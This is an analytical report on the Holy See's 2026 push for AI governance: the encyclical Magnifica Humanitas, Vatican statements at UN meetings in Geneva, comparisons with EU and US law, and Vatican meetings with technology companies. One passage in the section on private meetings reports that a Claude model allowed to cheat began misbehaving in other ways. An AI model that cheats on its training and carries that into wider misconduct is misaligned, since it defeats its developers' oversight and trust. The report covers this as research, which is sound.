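Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, thought people could act together without first resolving such disputes. In his introduction to UNESCO's *Human Rights* (1949), he recalled that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. A Catholic who sees the image of God in the woman, a humanist who believes in equality and a civil servant who wants fewer complaints could all agree that she should be given reasons and the name of an official.

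Maritain's approach works less well when people's reasons affect who they think counts as a person. The department's idea of dignity also leads it to condemn abortion and euthanasia, while many secular defenders of human rights accept both. Benefit decisions mostly avoid that dispute because everyone agrees that the applicants are persons. But if a functionalist came to believe that some future machine had a conscience, Leo's followers would probably still refuse to let it decide, and the two sides would then have to debate their reasons.

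## What rules does the Holy See ask for, and what did the Geneva meetings decide?

In a statement for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 7 July 2026, the day before the Pope's message to the AI for Good summit, Archbishop Balestrero asked governments for much that the message left out. He called for human oversight of every critical choice by an automated system, transparency about how such systems make decisions, and a way to trace responsibility from a system's developer to the organisation that uses it. On 9 July Sister Raffaella Petrini, speaking for Vatican City State at the WSIS Forum, asked for legal frameworks and independent oversight. None of these meetings could make binding law. The Dialogue's co-chairs later listed four areas where they saw agreement emerging, which did not include human oversight.

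### Balestrero's statement

*Robust governance on AI is needed to ensure it serves humanity* (de Carvalho, 2026), published by Vatican News, quoted the statement at length. Balestrero said that good governance means using AI without "outsourcing or surrendering responsibility to an algorithm", and that speed and efficiency should not come before the effect on people's lives. He did not define a critical choice. Refusing a patient an operation is clearly one, but a shop's automated rota could also cost a father his job if it keeps giving him shifts after the nursery closes.

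He wanted transparency mainly for accountability. Suppose a developer tests a loan-scoring model on people with monthly salaries, and a bank then uses it on farmers, who are paid once a year after the harvest. The model gives them low scores and the bank turns them down. If the developer kept records of its tests and the bank kept records of its settings, a court could see that the bank had used the model on a group it was never tested on. Without those records, each company could blame the other.

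Balestrero also warned that technology can do much more damage when "a few powerful corporations" control it and ethical frameworks and capable institutions are lacking. He asked for forms of cooperation that respect "the various levels of the global community", but did not propose a limit on the size of these companies. Respecting those levels is the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, under which a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do well. For instance, a town could decide whether to put cameras in its schools, but a model sold in 100 countries would need international rules.

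Balestrero may never have read the statement aloud. Adibuah wrote that the Holy See's mission published it, and the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, shows no Holy See speaker in the government plenary of 7 July. The co-chairs had invited delegations to email their texts, and they later ended the plenary early for lack of time and apologised to those who had not spoken. If Balestrero emailed his statement, fewer delegates heard his demands than heard the Pope's greeting the next morning.

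The Holy See was calling for AI regulation before Leo became pope. On 6 May 2025, two days before his election, the Holy See Mission (2025) in New York told a UN meeting that the international community had "an important responsibility to regulate the use of AI in its many forms".

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to supply the Dialogue with evidence. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair it. When they briefed diplomats in New York on 19 June 2026, the Holy See's delegation welcomed the panel's work.

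The statement (Holy See Mission, 2026) quotes paragraph 4 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where Leo wrote that new technologies are not yet fully predictable, which makes their long-term effects on dignity and the common good hard to assess. The delegation concluded that governments need a sound scientific basis for their rules. It also told the panel that technology is "never neutral", because every system embodies choices "through what it measures, ignores, and optimises". A good example is the American hospital program that measured patients' costs and ignored their needs. Ethics should therefore guide engineers from the start.

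The panel published its preliminary report less than two weeks later. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

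These findings support what the Holy See said about concentration and about rules falling behind, although the computing figures measure concentration among countries and Balestrero's complaint was about companies. The findings don't support any particular rule. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence, so a government can accept the whole report and still reject human oversight.

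Evidence is also scarcest on the question where the Holy See needs it most, which is how AI affects people's decisions. According to the UN transcript, a member of the panel said at the Dialogue's session on human rights that scientists know a lot about how well AI models perform but very little about how they affect decisions, including those of doctors and public servants.

### Paragraphs 105 to 111

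Leo sets out the programme behind these statements in paragraphs 105 to 111 of the encyclical. He first says that responsibility "must be clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for concrete decisions. He then calls for legal frameworks, independent oversight and, in some cases, a slower pace. He also treats data as a shared good and asks the world to "disarm" AI.

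Petrini repeated much of this on 9 July, in the address that appears in Vatican City State's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Is Never Purely a Technical Matter* (2026). She called for "solid legal frameworks" to guarantee independent oversight and adequate information for users. She also wanted governments to involve communities and "intermediary organizations" (bodies between the individual and the state, such as trade unions and patients' associations).

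Vatican City State has its own guidelines on AI, which took effect in January 2025. It says they are meant to guide innovation, not halt it. A five-member commission monitors how the state uses AI, but its members are officials of the state's own departments, so it does not provide the independent oversight that Petrini recommended to others.

The idea of data as a shared good is the most unusual part of the programme. A company that predicts traffic jams relies on the movements of millions of drivers, none of whom could have produced anything useful alone, so it seems odd for the company to own the whole result. The Church has long taught something similar about land and wealth in its Social Doctrine, which holds that private property is legitimate but the goods of the earth are meant for everyone. In Geneva, Petrini asked for much less, saying only that data ownership "must be appropriately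 regulated", which most technology companies could accept.

Pakistan's minister told the Dialogue that her country's planned policy treats data as a national asset, which the state holds in trust for its people. Mali's minister said southern countries have a sovereign right to collect and store their own data. Both governments want to take control of data away from foreign companies, but neither proposed sharing it with humanity. Some data, such as medical records, shouldn't be widely shared. Nobody can apply Leo's principle without rules on privacy and access, and the Holy See has not proposed any.

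Leo's call to "disarm" AI covers military, commercial and political competition for dominance. The Holy See has a definite proposal for the military part, the treaty and moratorium on autonomous weapons, but nothing comparable for the commercial part. A government that wanted to act on the commercial part would have to choose its own measures, such as blocking large AI companies from taking over small ones or paying for computers that universities can use.

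### Who chooses a machine's values?

In paragraph 107 Leo argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on intended goals and values, is not enough to make AI safe for society if a few companies choose those values.

A man with a terminal illness might ask a chatbot about assisted dying. The developer could train it to explain the law and list clinics, to urge him to see a doctor first, or to decline to discuss it. A Dutch doctor and a Catholic bishop would probably disagree about which answer is right. If the chatbot reliably gives the answer its developer chose, the engineers have succeeded at alignment, but the doctor and the bishop still disagree, and neither they nor the man had any part in the choice. Because the same model answers people in many countries, its developer has made that choice for far more people than any hospital's ethics committee could.

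Leo claims that even if engineers fully succeeded at alignment, it would still be an open question who had the right to choose the model's values. He does not dismiss the engineers' work. A model that ignores its training won't act on anyone's values, however fairly people chose them.

Customers have some protection because they can switch to another chatbot if they dislike the one they use. But only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and users rarely know enough about a model's values to compare it with a rival. Job applicants can't switch away from the software an employer uses to assess them.

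A more serious difficulty is deciding who else should choose. Governments are one alternative, but few people who worry about corporate control would feel safer with the approach a Russian deputy minister described to the Dialogue. He said his country had trained models on its "national values" and traditions, and offered to help other countries do the same. Leo can't leave the choice entirely to voters either, because he holds that human dignity does not depend on anyone's agreement. If a worldwide poll favoured a chatbot that helped with assisted dying, he would still think it wrong. Paragraph 107 is therefore a good argument against leaving the choice to a few companies, but gives little guidance on who should choose instead.

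Open systems offer a partial answer. The head of Current AI, a non-profit partnership of governments, foundations and companies, told the Dialogue that the group was about to launch a chatbot made entirely of open components, with a Swiss model, Finnish computing power and Indian data. Anyone with the skill, including people with bad values, could inspect such a system and change its values.

### What developers publish about their models' values

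Leading developers have become more open about these choices in the past few years. Since 2024, OpenAI has published its Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. Under the spec, OpenAI's own rules outrank instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those instructions outrank the user's. In January 2026, Anthropic published a "constitution" that describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. When values conflict, the company generally wants Claude to give priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on the text.

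Both companies have also consulted the public. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. It also reports that a model trained on the public's rules was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in tests. OpenAI asked over 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' answers, as described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It then changed some passages of the Model Spec and decided against other changes.

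Publication meets part of Leo's objection, since critics can now dispute the published text and check whether the models follow it. The consultations meet less of it. Their samples were tiny, and the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Leo's complaint is about power, and people who are consulted have none if the company can ignore what they say.

### How the demands compare with existing law

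European law comes closest to the human oversight that Balestrero asked for. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, a company or public office generally may not make a decision with serious effects on someone by automated means alone. There are exceptions, such as when the person has consented, but even then they can usually ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

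A company could try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. These duties are not yet in force. Tanner and colleagues note that the EU deferred the high-risk rules by 16 months in the summer of 2026, although the Act's transparency rules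 took effect on 2 August. Companies now have until 2 December 2027 to comply in most of these areas, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act also contains something close to Balestrero's chain of accountability. The developer of a high-risk system has to test and document it, and the organisation using it has to follow the instructions, monitor the results and keep records. A user who substantially modifies the system takes on the developer's duties. In the example of the bank and the farmers, these rules would make it much easier to find out who was at fault.

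The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a directive on AI liability in 2025. A newer directive on defective products makes software companies liable to compensate people for injury and damage to property, but not for a wrongly refused loan. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

The best-known American state laws on AI deal mostly with different dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for such reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law would help a family that loses its benefits to a faulty program.

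Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's new law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. The federal government has avoided such requirements. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release.

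California's privacy regulations show how detailed a demand for human oversight needs to be. From January 2027, they will require many businesses to warn people before software makes a significant decision about them, such as whether to hire them, and often to let them opt out. A business that relies on human reviewers can avoid these duties only if the reviewers know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

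Balestrero's statement contains no such test. An official who clicks "approve" 300 times a day might count as human oversight under his wording, and the experiments on biased recommendations suggest this would be poor protection. Petrini did not say who should appoint or pay the independent overseers, or whether they could take a system out of use.

Some vagueness is reasonable in a short statement to 193 countries with different legal systems, and the Holy See doesn't claim expertise in drafting technical laws. But a government can support "human oversight" in Geneva and change nothing at home. The Dutch minister offered the Dialogue an example that is easier to check, a public register of about 1,500 algorithms used by nearly 350 public bodies.

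### Would a slower pace do harm?

Critics could object that the slower pace Leo calls for would make people wait for useful technology and let less scrupulous rivals get ahead. In paragraph 106 he replies that going more slowly is a way to care responsibly for the human family, not opposition to progress. The Holy See's delegates seem to expect such objections. On 19 June they described assessing risks as "an act of responsibility", on 7 July Balestrero denied wanting limits "as obstacles for their own sake", and on 9 July Petrini repeated Leo's reply almost word for word.

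Petrini asked for a slower pace specifically "when adopting AI", and for adoption the reply is often convincing. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had tested it thoroughly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Those hospitals would have lost very little by adopting it more slowly.

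Delaying a useful program can also lead to deaths, though. If a program that reads brain scans would save 10 stroke patients a month, then 120 patients it could have saved would die during a year of testing before anyone uses it. Care for the human family is a reason to prevent those deaths as well as deaths from a bad program, so paragraph 106 alone can't settle whether to delay. The health service could introduce the program in a randomly chosen half of its hospitals and compare the results to decide whether to extend it to the rest. If the program works, 60 patients who could have been saved would still die during the year. If it is harmful, half of the patients would never be exposed to it. Leo's words would support either this approach or a complete delay.

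Slow evaluations can also fall behind AI's progress. If the size of the tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, the newest agents will manage tasks roughly three to eight times as large by the end of a year's testing. A hospital can handle this by continuing to use the version it tested, but a government trying to judge the most advanced models can't, because the risks it worries about come from the newest ones.

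The objection about rivals is weak against slower adoption, since a benefits office in Lisbon does not compete with one in Shanghai. It is much stronger against slowing the development of the most advanced models. If only the more careful companies slow down, the less careful ones may take the lead, which would be worse by Leo's standards. But every competitor can make the same argument about the others, so all may keep racing even if all would prefer to go slower.

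The only real solution to that is an agreement between the main competitors, with some means of checking that they keep it. The idea of "disarming" AI suggests such an agreement, but paragraph 106 alone does not. At the Dialogue, Romania's representative welcomed talks already under way between the leading AI powers. Meanwhile, China was building its own AI organisation, which 29 countries had signed up to by late July, and the United States was promoting its technology to partner countries.

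### What the Dialogue produced

Governments and other participants came to the Dialogue to exchange views, not to negotiate a treaty. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, complain in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that the Dialogue has no legal authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. Its main product is a non-binding summary in which the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, record what they heard.

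CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries. Tammsaar gave higher figures in his closing speech, over 4,200 registered participants and nearly 170 states, presumably because some people registered and didn't come.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which López and Tammsaar saw "emerging convergence": the promise of AI weighed against its risks, the divides between countries in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation. The table compares these with the Holy See's main points and gives examples of ministers who raised the same matters in the 7 July plenary.

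| The Holy See's point | Ministers who raised it | In the four areas? |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | India, Indonesia, Pakistan | No |
| Transparency | Italy, the Netherlands | No |
| Accountability | Ireland, Mozambique | No |
| Concentrated corporate power | Italy, Mozambique | No, but they include the point that no single company can govern AI alone |
| Human dignity | Chad, Mozambique | Partly, as human rights |
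| International cooperation | Nearly all | Yes |

The Holy See was far from alone in asking for human oversight. Oversight was also on the official agenda, which the United Nations took from the General Assembly's resolution, and it ranked high in the written submissions before the meeting, so its absence from the four areas is a little surprising.

The submissions suggest that governments could all agree more easily on closing the gap between countries than on rules that some of them might have to enforce against their own companies. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computers and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Many of the ministers came from countries that have little AI to oversee, and Indonesia's minister summed up her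 position as "capacity before compliance".

The two aims overlap more than this suggests, because oversight takes skill. According to eTrade for all, Aneja told one session that a "lack of oversight capacity" was among the least-discussed divides. A ministry with no one who can test a benefits program can't oversee it, whatever the law requires. Agreement on capacity could therefore help with what Balestrero wanted, if governments spend the money on inspectors as well as computers.

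At the session on human rights, the organisers asked the audience who should be responsible for what AI agents do. Developers came first, followed by states and then the organisations that use the agents. Balestrero's chain of responsibility includes developers and users but not the states that allow a system onto the market. A vice president of the Korean telecoms company KT raised a problem that neither list solves. When agents from several companies work together, each may follow a different definition of risk, and it is hard to say whose mistake caused the harm.

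The United States took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science and technology office, told the plenary that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security "agile enough" to meet new challenges without stifling innovation. Her position conflicts directly with Petrini's demand for legal frameworks, and the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. Aneja and Gupta describe the country as absent or on the margins, though Strickland did state its disagreement at the plenary.

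Aneja and Gupta also found that the Dialogue included too little discussion of those causing the harms it covered, including the leading AI companies. Balestrero did not name any companies either, but his statement was more direct than the co-chairs' list.

In his closing speech, Tammsaar said the world has principles for governing AI but lacks "practical mechanisms". The Holy See's statements have the same weakness, offering far more principles than mechanisms.

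### The summit's results

The AI for Good summit was even less of a law-making body. Its most visible result was the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of roughly 44 heads of state, UN officials and company executives. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. Other members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The commission first met on 8 July, the day Balestrero read the Pope's message, and made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority.

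Balestrero had warned about the power of a few corporations the day before executives from several of the largest met with presidents. The commission could increase that power by giving executives an early say in public policy, but it could also give small countries like Togo and Namibia direct access to people they would otherwise struggle to reach. It is too new to judge, and its stated priority has little to do with controlling companies.

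The summit also produced a new working group on AI agents. According to ITU, the group is to develop ways to identify agents and keep their behaviour accountable "throughout their lifecycle". This is the closest the summit came to Balestrero's demands. ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law, but manufacturers often follow them so that their products will work together. If the group can agree on a standard for recording which company's agent did what, it could strengthen the chain of accountability more than another declaration would.

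### The next session

The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Dialogue. The scientific panel will publish another report before then. Tammsaar asked delegations to bring commitments that name who will carry them out, rather than restate principles.

That session may be the last, because the General Assembly has so far authorised the Dialogue to convene only once more, as Tanner and colleagues note, although over 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue. As of late 2026, Bahrain was leading early work towards a study of a possible global AI treaty, with a focus on safety risks and respect for each country's own priorities. If governments ever negotiated such a treaty, the Holy See could press for binding rules on human oversight.

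## With whom does the Holy See discuss AI?

The Holy See discusses AI mainly with diplomats, academics, other religious leaders and people from technology companies, most of them American. When Cardinal Parolin offered the Geneva summit "openness to dialogue" in July 2026, Vatican officials had been meeting Silicon Valley executives for about ten years, often in private. Critics say these meetings make the companies look responsible without obliging them to do anything. Defenders reply that the Church has to meet people to influence them.

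### The panel in Geneva

Three speakers discussed the encyclical in a public conversation on 8 July, with Archbishop Balestrero as moderator. Paolo Carozza teaches law and political science at the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana, and co-chairs Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. According to the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, he spoke about ethics in AI development and what the encyclical offers to universities and large technology companies. Artur Kluz, who heads Kluz Ventures and founded a prize for technology that promotes peace, spoke as an entrepreneur about how Leo's guidance could help.

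Monsignor Paul Tighe, the secretary of the Vatican's department for culture and education, explained why the Holy See takes part in the debate. He added that an encyclical continues its journey as communities receive, interpret and apply it. Nur Sulyna Abdullah of the ITU closed the session by saying that human dignity and the common good must remain the criteria for judging whether technology serves humanity.

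Neither the foundation nor Vatican City State, which called the three perspectives "complementary", reported any disagreement. That is normal for an event of this kind, but it means there is little evidence that anyone challenged the Pope's diplomats.

The foundation also wrote that the speakers "represent the stakeholders" the Holy See had consulted for the encyclical. The speakers were a law professor, an investor and a bishop, who hardly represent the engineers, officials, parents and teachers mentioned in that morning's message.

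Carozza does not work for Meta, although the company funds the board. Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts, which is more than companies usually promise the Holy See, but it can still reject the board's wider recommendations.

### Christopher Olah at the Vatican

The Pope's best-known meeting with a technology company was the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Leo presented in the Vatican's Synod Hall on 25 May 2026. He was the first pope to attend such a launch in person, according to AsiaNews' *Leo XIV* (2026). Speakers included three cardinals, two theologians and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah, an atheist, leads the company's interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models.

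Olah said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". His speech, which Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026), lists geopolitical pressure, pride, ambition, and the need to stay commercially viable and keep up with the best research. He said these would always influence people in the industry, however sincere they were, so he asked for outside critics, "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

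This was a frank admission from someone in his position, but he kept it general and gave no example of Anthropic giving in to such pressure. He also asked for critics, whereas the encyclical asks for legal frameworks and independent oversight. Unlike a regulator, a critic cannot make a failing company stop.

Olah then said he wanted the Church's help with three questions. He asked how poor countries could share in the gains from AI if it replaces human labour on a large scale, and said nobody has a mechanism for this. He asked what a flourishing life would look like once AI models are everywhere. Finally, he said his team had found internal states in the models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he didn't know what this meant.

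Leo XIV thanked Olah and accepted, in the name of the Church, his "invitation to walk together". The Pope called it a sign of hope that people could listen to one another despite their differences. He then told the same audience, with Olah present, that AI needs to be disarmed.

Leo did not directly answer the question about the models' inner states. But he said that a person has an "interiority" that no machine can replace, and the encyclical denies that AI has a conscience, so he and Olah may well disagree. If the Church and Anthropic kept talking, they would eventually have to discuss that disagreement.

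### Ten years of private meetings

The Minerva Dialogues, yearly closed-door conferences in Rome, are the oldest regular channel between the Vatican and Silicon Valley. They began in 2016 at the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva, whose convent is where Galileo had to renounce his belief that the Earth goes round the sun, as The Atlantic recounted in April 2026. Participants have included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Microsoft's Kevin Scott.

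Hoffman told the magazine about a discussion of criminal sentencing. He thought AI might make better judges than people if engineers could solve the technical problems. A Catholic participant interrupted him to ask, "Don't we as humans have a right to be judged by humans?" Leo made the same argument about grave decisions years later in the encyclical. Hoffman remembered the question, but that doesn't mean it changed what anyone in the room built.

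Tighe explained the Vatican's approach in an interview with Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University (*The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*, Green, 2022). He compared talks between scientists and believers to diplomacy. The two sides first look for points of agreement, and the trust they build then lets them raise "the more difficult issues". This is a reasonable way to start, but when the meetings are private, outsiders can't tell whether the difficult issues ever came up.

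Anthropic's contacts with Catholics are more recent. In October 2025 Charles Camosy, a Catholic moral theologian, received an email introducing him to Olah, who was looking for "Catholic voices", according to Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026). Green and Father Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest with training in computer science, visited the company that December. Longer meetings followed, including one in April 2026 between about 15 Christian leaders and the people who build Claude. Green, McGuire and Tighe were also among the outside experts who commented on Claude's constitution.

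Of those three, only Tighe is a senior Vatican official. Green and McGuire belong to an institute that works with his department. Neither they nor Camosy speak for the Holy See. In March Camosy organised a legal brief in which Catholic scholars supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. A reader could easily mistake the brief for the Pope taking the company's side in court.

Some of the talks were about practical problems. Olah told The Atlantic that when researchers let Claude cheat, it started to behave badly in other ways too. He theorizes that the model infers from its cheating that it is a bad character and then acts like one. McGuire suggested teaching Claude the Catholic idea of mercy, under which someone can do wrong, be forgiven and remain a good person. As of April, Olah was considering whether to use the idea in training.

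### The Rome Call

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is more public than the Minerva Dialogues. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, launched it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Signatories commit to six principles, which the Roya Institute (2026), a recent signatory, lists as transparency, inclusion, responsibility, fairness, reliability, and security and privacy. IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics* adds that signatories promised to promote AI that is centred on people and does not replace them.

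Cisco signed the Rome Call later, followed by Qualcomm in June 2025 and Salesforce in October 2025. Representatives of Judaism and Islam joined in 2023, and the Rome Call organisation counted eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories at an event in Hiroshima in July 2024. The TelecomDrive (2025) announcement of Qualcomm's signing named Microsoft, IBM and Cisco as earlier signatories. The organisers would surely have mentioned Google or OpenAI if either had already signed.

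The Rome Call isn't legally binding, and signing it doesn't show whether a company has put ethics into practice. A company could claim to meet the transparency principle by publishing a page about its values, or it could let outside researchers test the software it sells to employers. Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro, president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, said at the Salesforce signing that the aim was "translating ethics into practice", according to the academy's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025).

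Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics in Rome, has advised both Francis and Leo on AI. He popularised the term "algorethics" for ethics that engineers build into algorithms from the start. AI and Faith, an organisation that brings religious thinkers together with technologists, calls him a "point person for the Vatican on AI". He also sat on the UN advisory body that in 2024 recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

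### The Vatican's own committees

In late 2021 Tighe told Green that the Vatican was "not the most coordinated administrative unit". Several departments and academies were holding their own conferences on AI, and he hoped the Secretariat of State would bring them together.

Leo chose a different arrangement on 12 May 2026, when he approved an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, drawn from several Vatican departments. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026) lists its seven member bodies: the departments for human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication, and the pontifical academies for life, sciences and social sciences. Tighe is a member, and Cardinal Michael Czerny, the former head of the human development department, coordinates the work.

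The Secretariat of State is only an observer on the commission, so the commission is unlikely to decide what Balestrero asks for at the UN. The commission's main task is to help Vatican bodies share information and projects, including policies on how the Holy See uses AI.

At their first meeting, on 17 June, the members described their existing projects, discussed making a list of them, and considered guidelines for using AI within the Holy See, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) reported that in early December Czerny said they were still "just getting started" and met about once a month. He hoped to propose guidelines for the Vatican's departments, dioceses, priests and ordinary Catholics.

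Vatican City State's guidelines of January 2025 ban, among other things, AI systems that discriminate against people or manipulate them subliminally. The officials who monitor the state's use of AI come from its legal office, its telecommunications and computing department, and its security and civil protection services. One of them, Davide Giordano, was in the delegation to Geneva.

These rules apply to a tiny state with a small workforce. They give the Vatican some practical experience that is useful in advising others, but they don't bind companies that sell AI elsewhere. The departments that help the Pope govern the worldwide Church were still waiting for common guidelines after he had asked governments for legal frameworks.

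### Do the meetings give companies moral credit?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Leo's decision to share a stage with Olah led critics to say the Vatican was tacitly endorsing Anthropic. Some called it "pope washing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies advertise small environmental projects to distract from their pollution. Customers may think better of a company that has been photographed with the Pope, even if it has promised nothing.

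Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, called the unease about Olah's appearance "a valid concern". He welcomed Anthropic's interest in ethics but worried that the event might seem to endorse building superintelligent AI as long as researchers can understand what it is thinking. He told reporters in Rome that nobody yet knows how to control such systems.

Green, who has seen the company's staff at work, defends them. "It's not ethics washing," he told Scientific American, adding that religious thinkers would quickly notice insincerity. He is well informed, but he also took part in the meetings and would look foolish if they turned out to be a publicity exercise. He recalled working on ethics materials with Google and other companies around 2018, and said some of those companies later had trouble with ethics anyway.

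Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether executives mean what they say. She would look instead at their actions and business incentives. This is the better approach, and Olah's own speech supports it, since he said the incentives influence even people with good intentions.

The Vatican also took a political risk by inviting only one AI company, Anthropic, to the launch. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs American candidates who favour AI regulation, and David Sacks, then President Trump's main adviser on AI, accused the company of seeking rules that would suit it. The Vatican could therefore be accused of favouring one competitor. It could have reduced that risk by inviting several companies, as it did for a conference in June 2025. RealClearReligion's *When Silicon Valley Seeks the Sacred* (2025) reports that executives from Google,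 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic attended that conference.

The meetings might also make the Church less willing to criticise. The Atlantic suggested that Leo could endanger the relationship with the industry if he became too critical of AI. The Geneva message was milder, but that is only weak evidence of such restraint, and the encyclical and the speech of 25 May are strong evidence against it.

### Who is missing?

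On 25 May, Leo mentioned people with no voice in decisions and said that those who design AI systems and those affected by them would have to build the future together. By that standard, the public guest lists are lopsided, because neither the launch nor the Geneva panel had a speaker invited as someone an algorithm had harmed, such as a patient whose insurer stopped paying for care.

Data workers, who could tell the Pope things about the industry that Olah could not, were also missing. They label images and text to train models, and many also sort through violent or sexual material so developers can filter it out. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had done this for OpenAI, through a contractor, for less than $2 an hour.

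*Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026), from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, reports that Léocadie Lushombo, a theologian at Santa Clara, did speak at the launch about vulnerable workers and giving people in the global South a voice. That is valuable, but different from hearing the workers themselves. The new commission's plans have the same gap. Its report on the June meeting stresses dialogue with "the academic, scientific, and business communities" and with bishops, but does not mention workers or their unions.

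The Vatican has heard from some groups that deal directly with harm. Child Helpline International and Common Sense Media signed Fondazione Child and Child Dignity Alliance's *The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a declaration from a Vatican meeting in November 2025. Leo may also have met privately with people the Vatican never named, since someone must have given him the troubling accounts he mentioned.

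Chinese companies are also absent from these discussions. A Religion News Service commentary proposed that Leo hold listening sessions in Silicon Valley and invite people from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. Talking mostly to American companies won't be enough if the Holy See wants AI companies everywhere to accept limits.

The Church could fill some of these gaps more easily than most governments could. It has parishes in Nairobi and Manila, where many data workers live, and a bishop there could find 20 of them more easily than a UN office in Geneva could. However, these workers may have signed confidentiality agreements and, unlike a visiting executive, would risk their jobs by talking.

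### Why the Church talks to companies anyway

Father Éric Salobir, who helped found the Minerva Dialogues, thinks opposing AI is useless. "You can disagree with the rain, but you will still be wet," he told The Atlantic. The comparison is poor because AI, unlike rain, results from decisions that a few companies make every month about what to build. Czerny said at the launch that AI's direction "depends on our choices".

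Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago makes a better case. He admits that technology companies could manipulate the Church, but thinks it should "stay in the game" and try to convince the people who run them. Those people make decisions that no law yet covers, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who is thinking of suicide. If the Church stays away, they will still make those decisions, but with other people's advice.

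Camosy expected Olah's presence to give the encyclical credibility in Silicon Valley, where engineers might otherwise ignore it. The Church also learns from these meetings. Tighe said that the expertise it needs is spread around the world, and a pope who wants to write about AI has to ask people who understand it.

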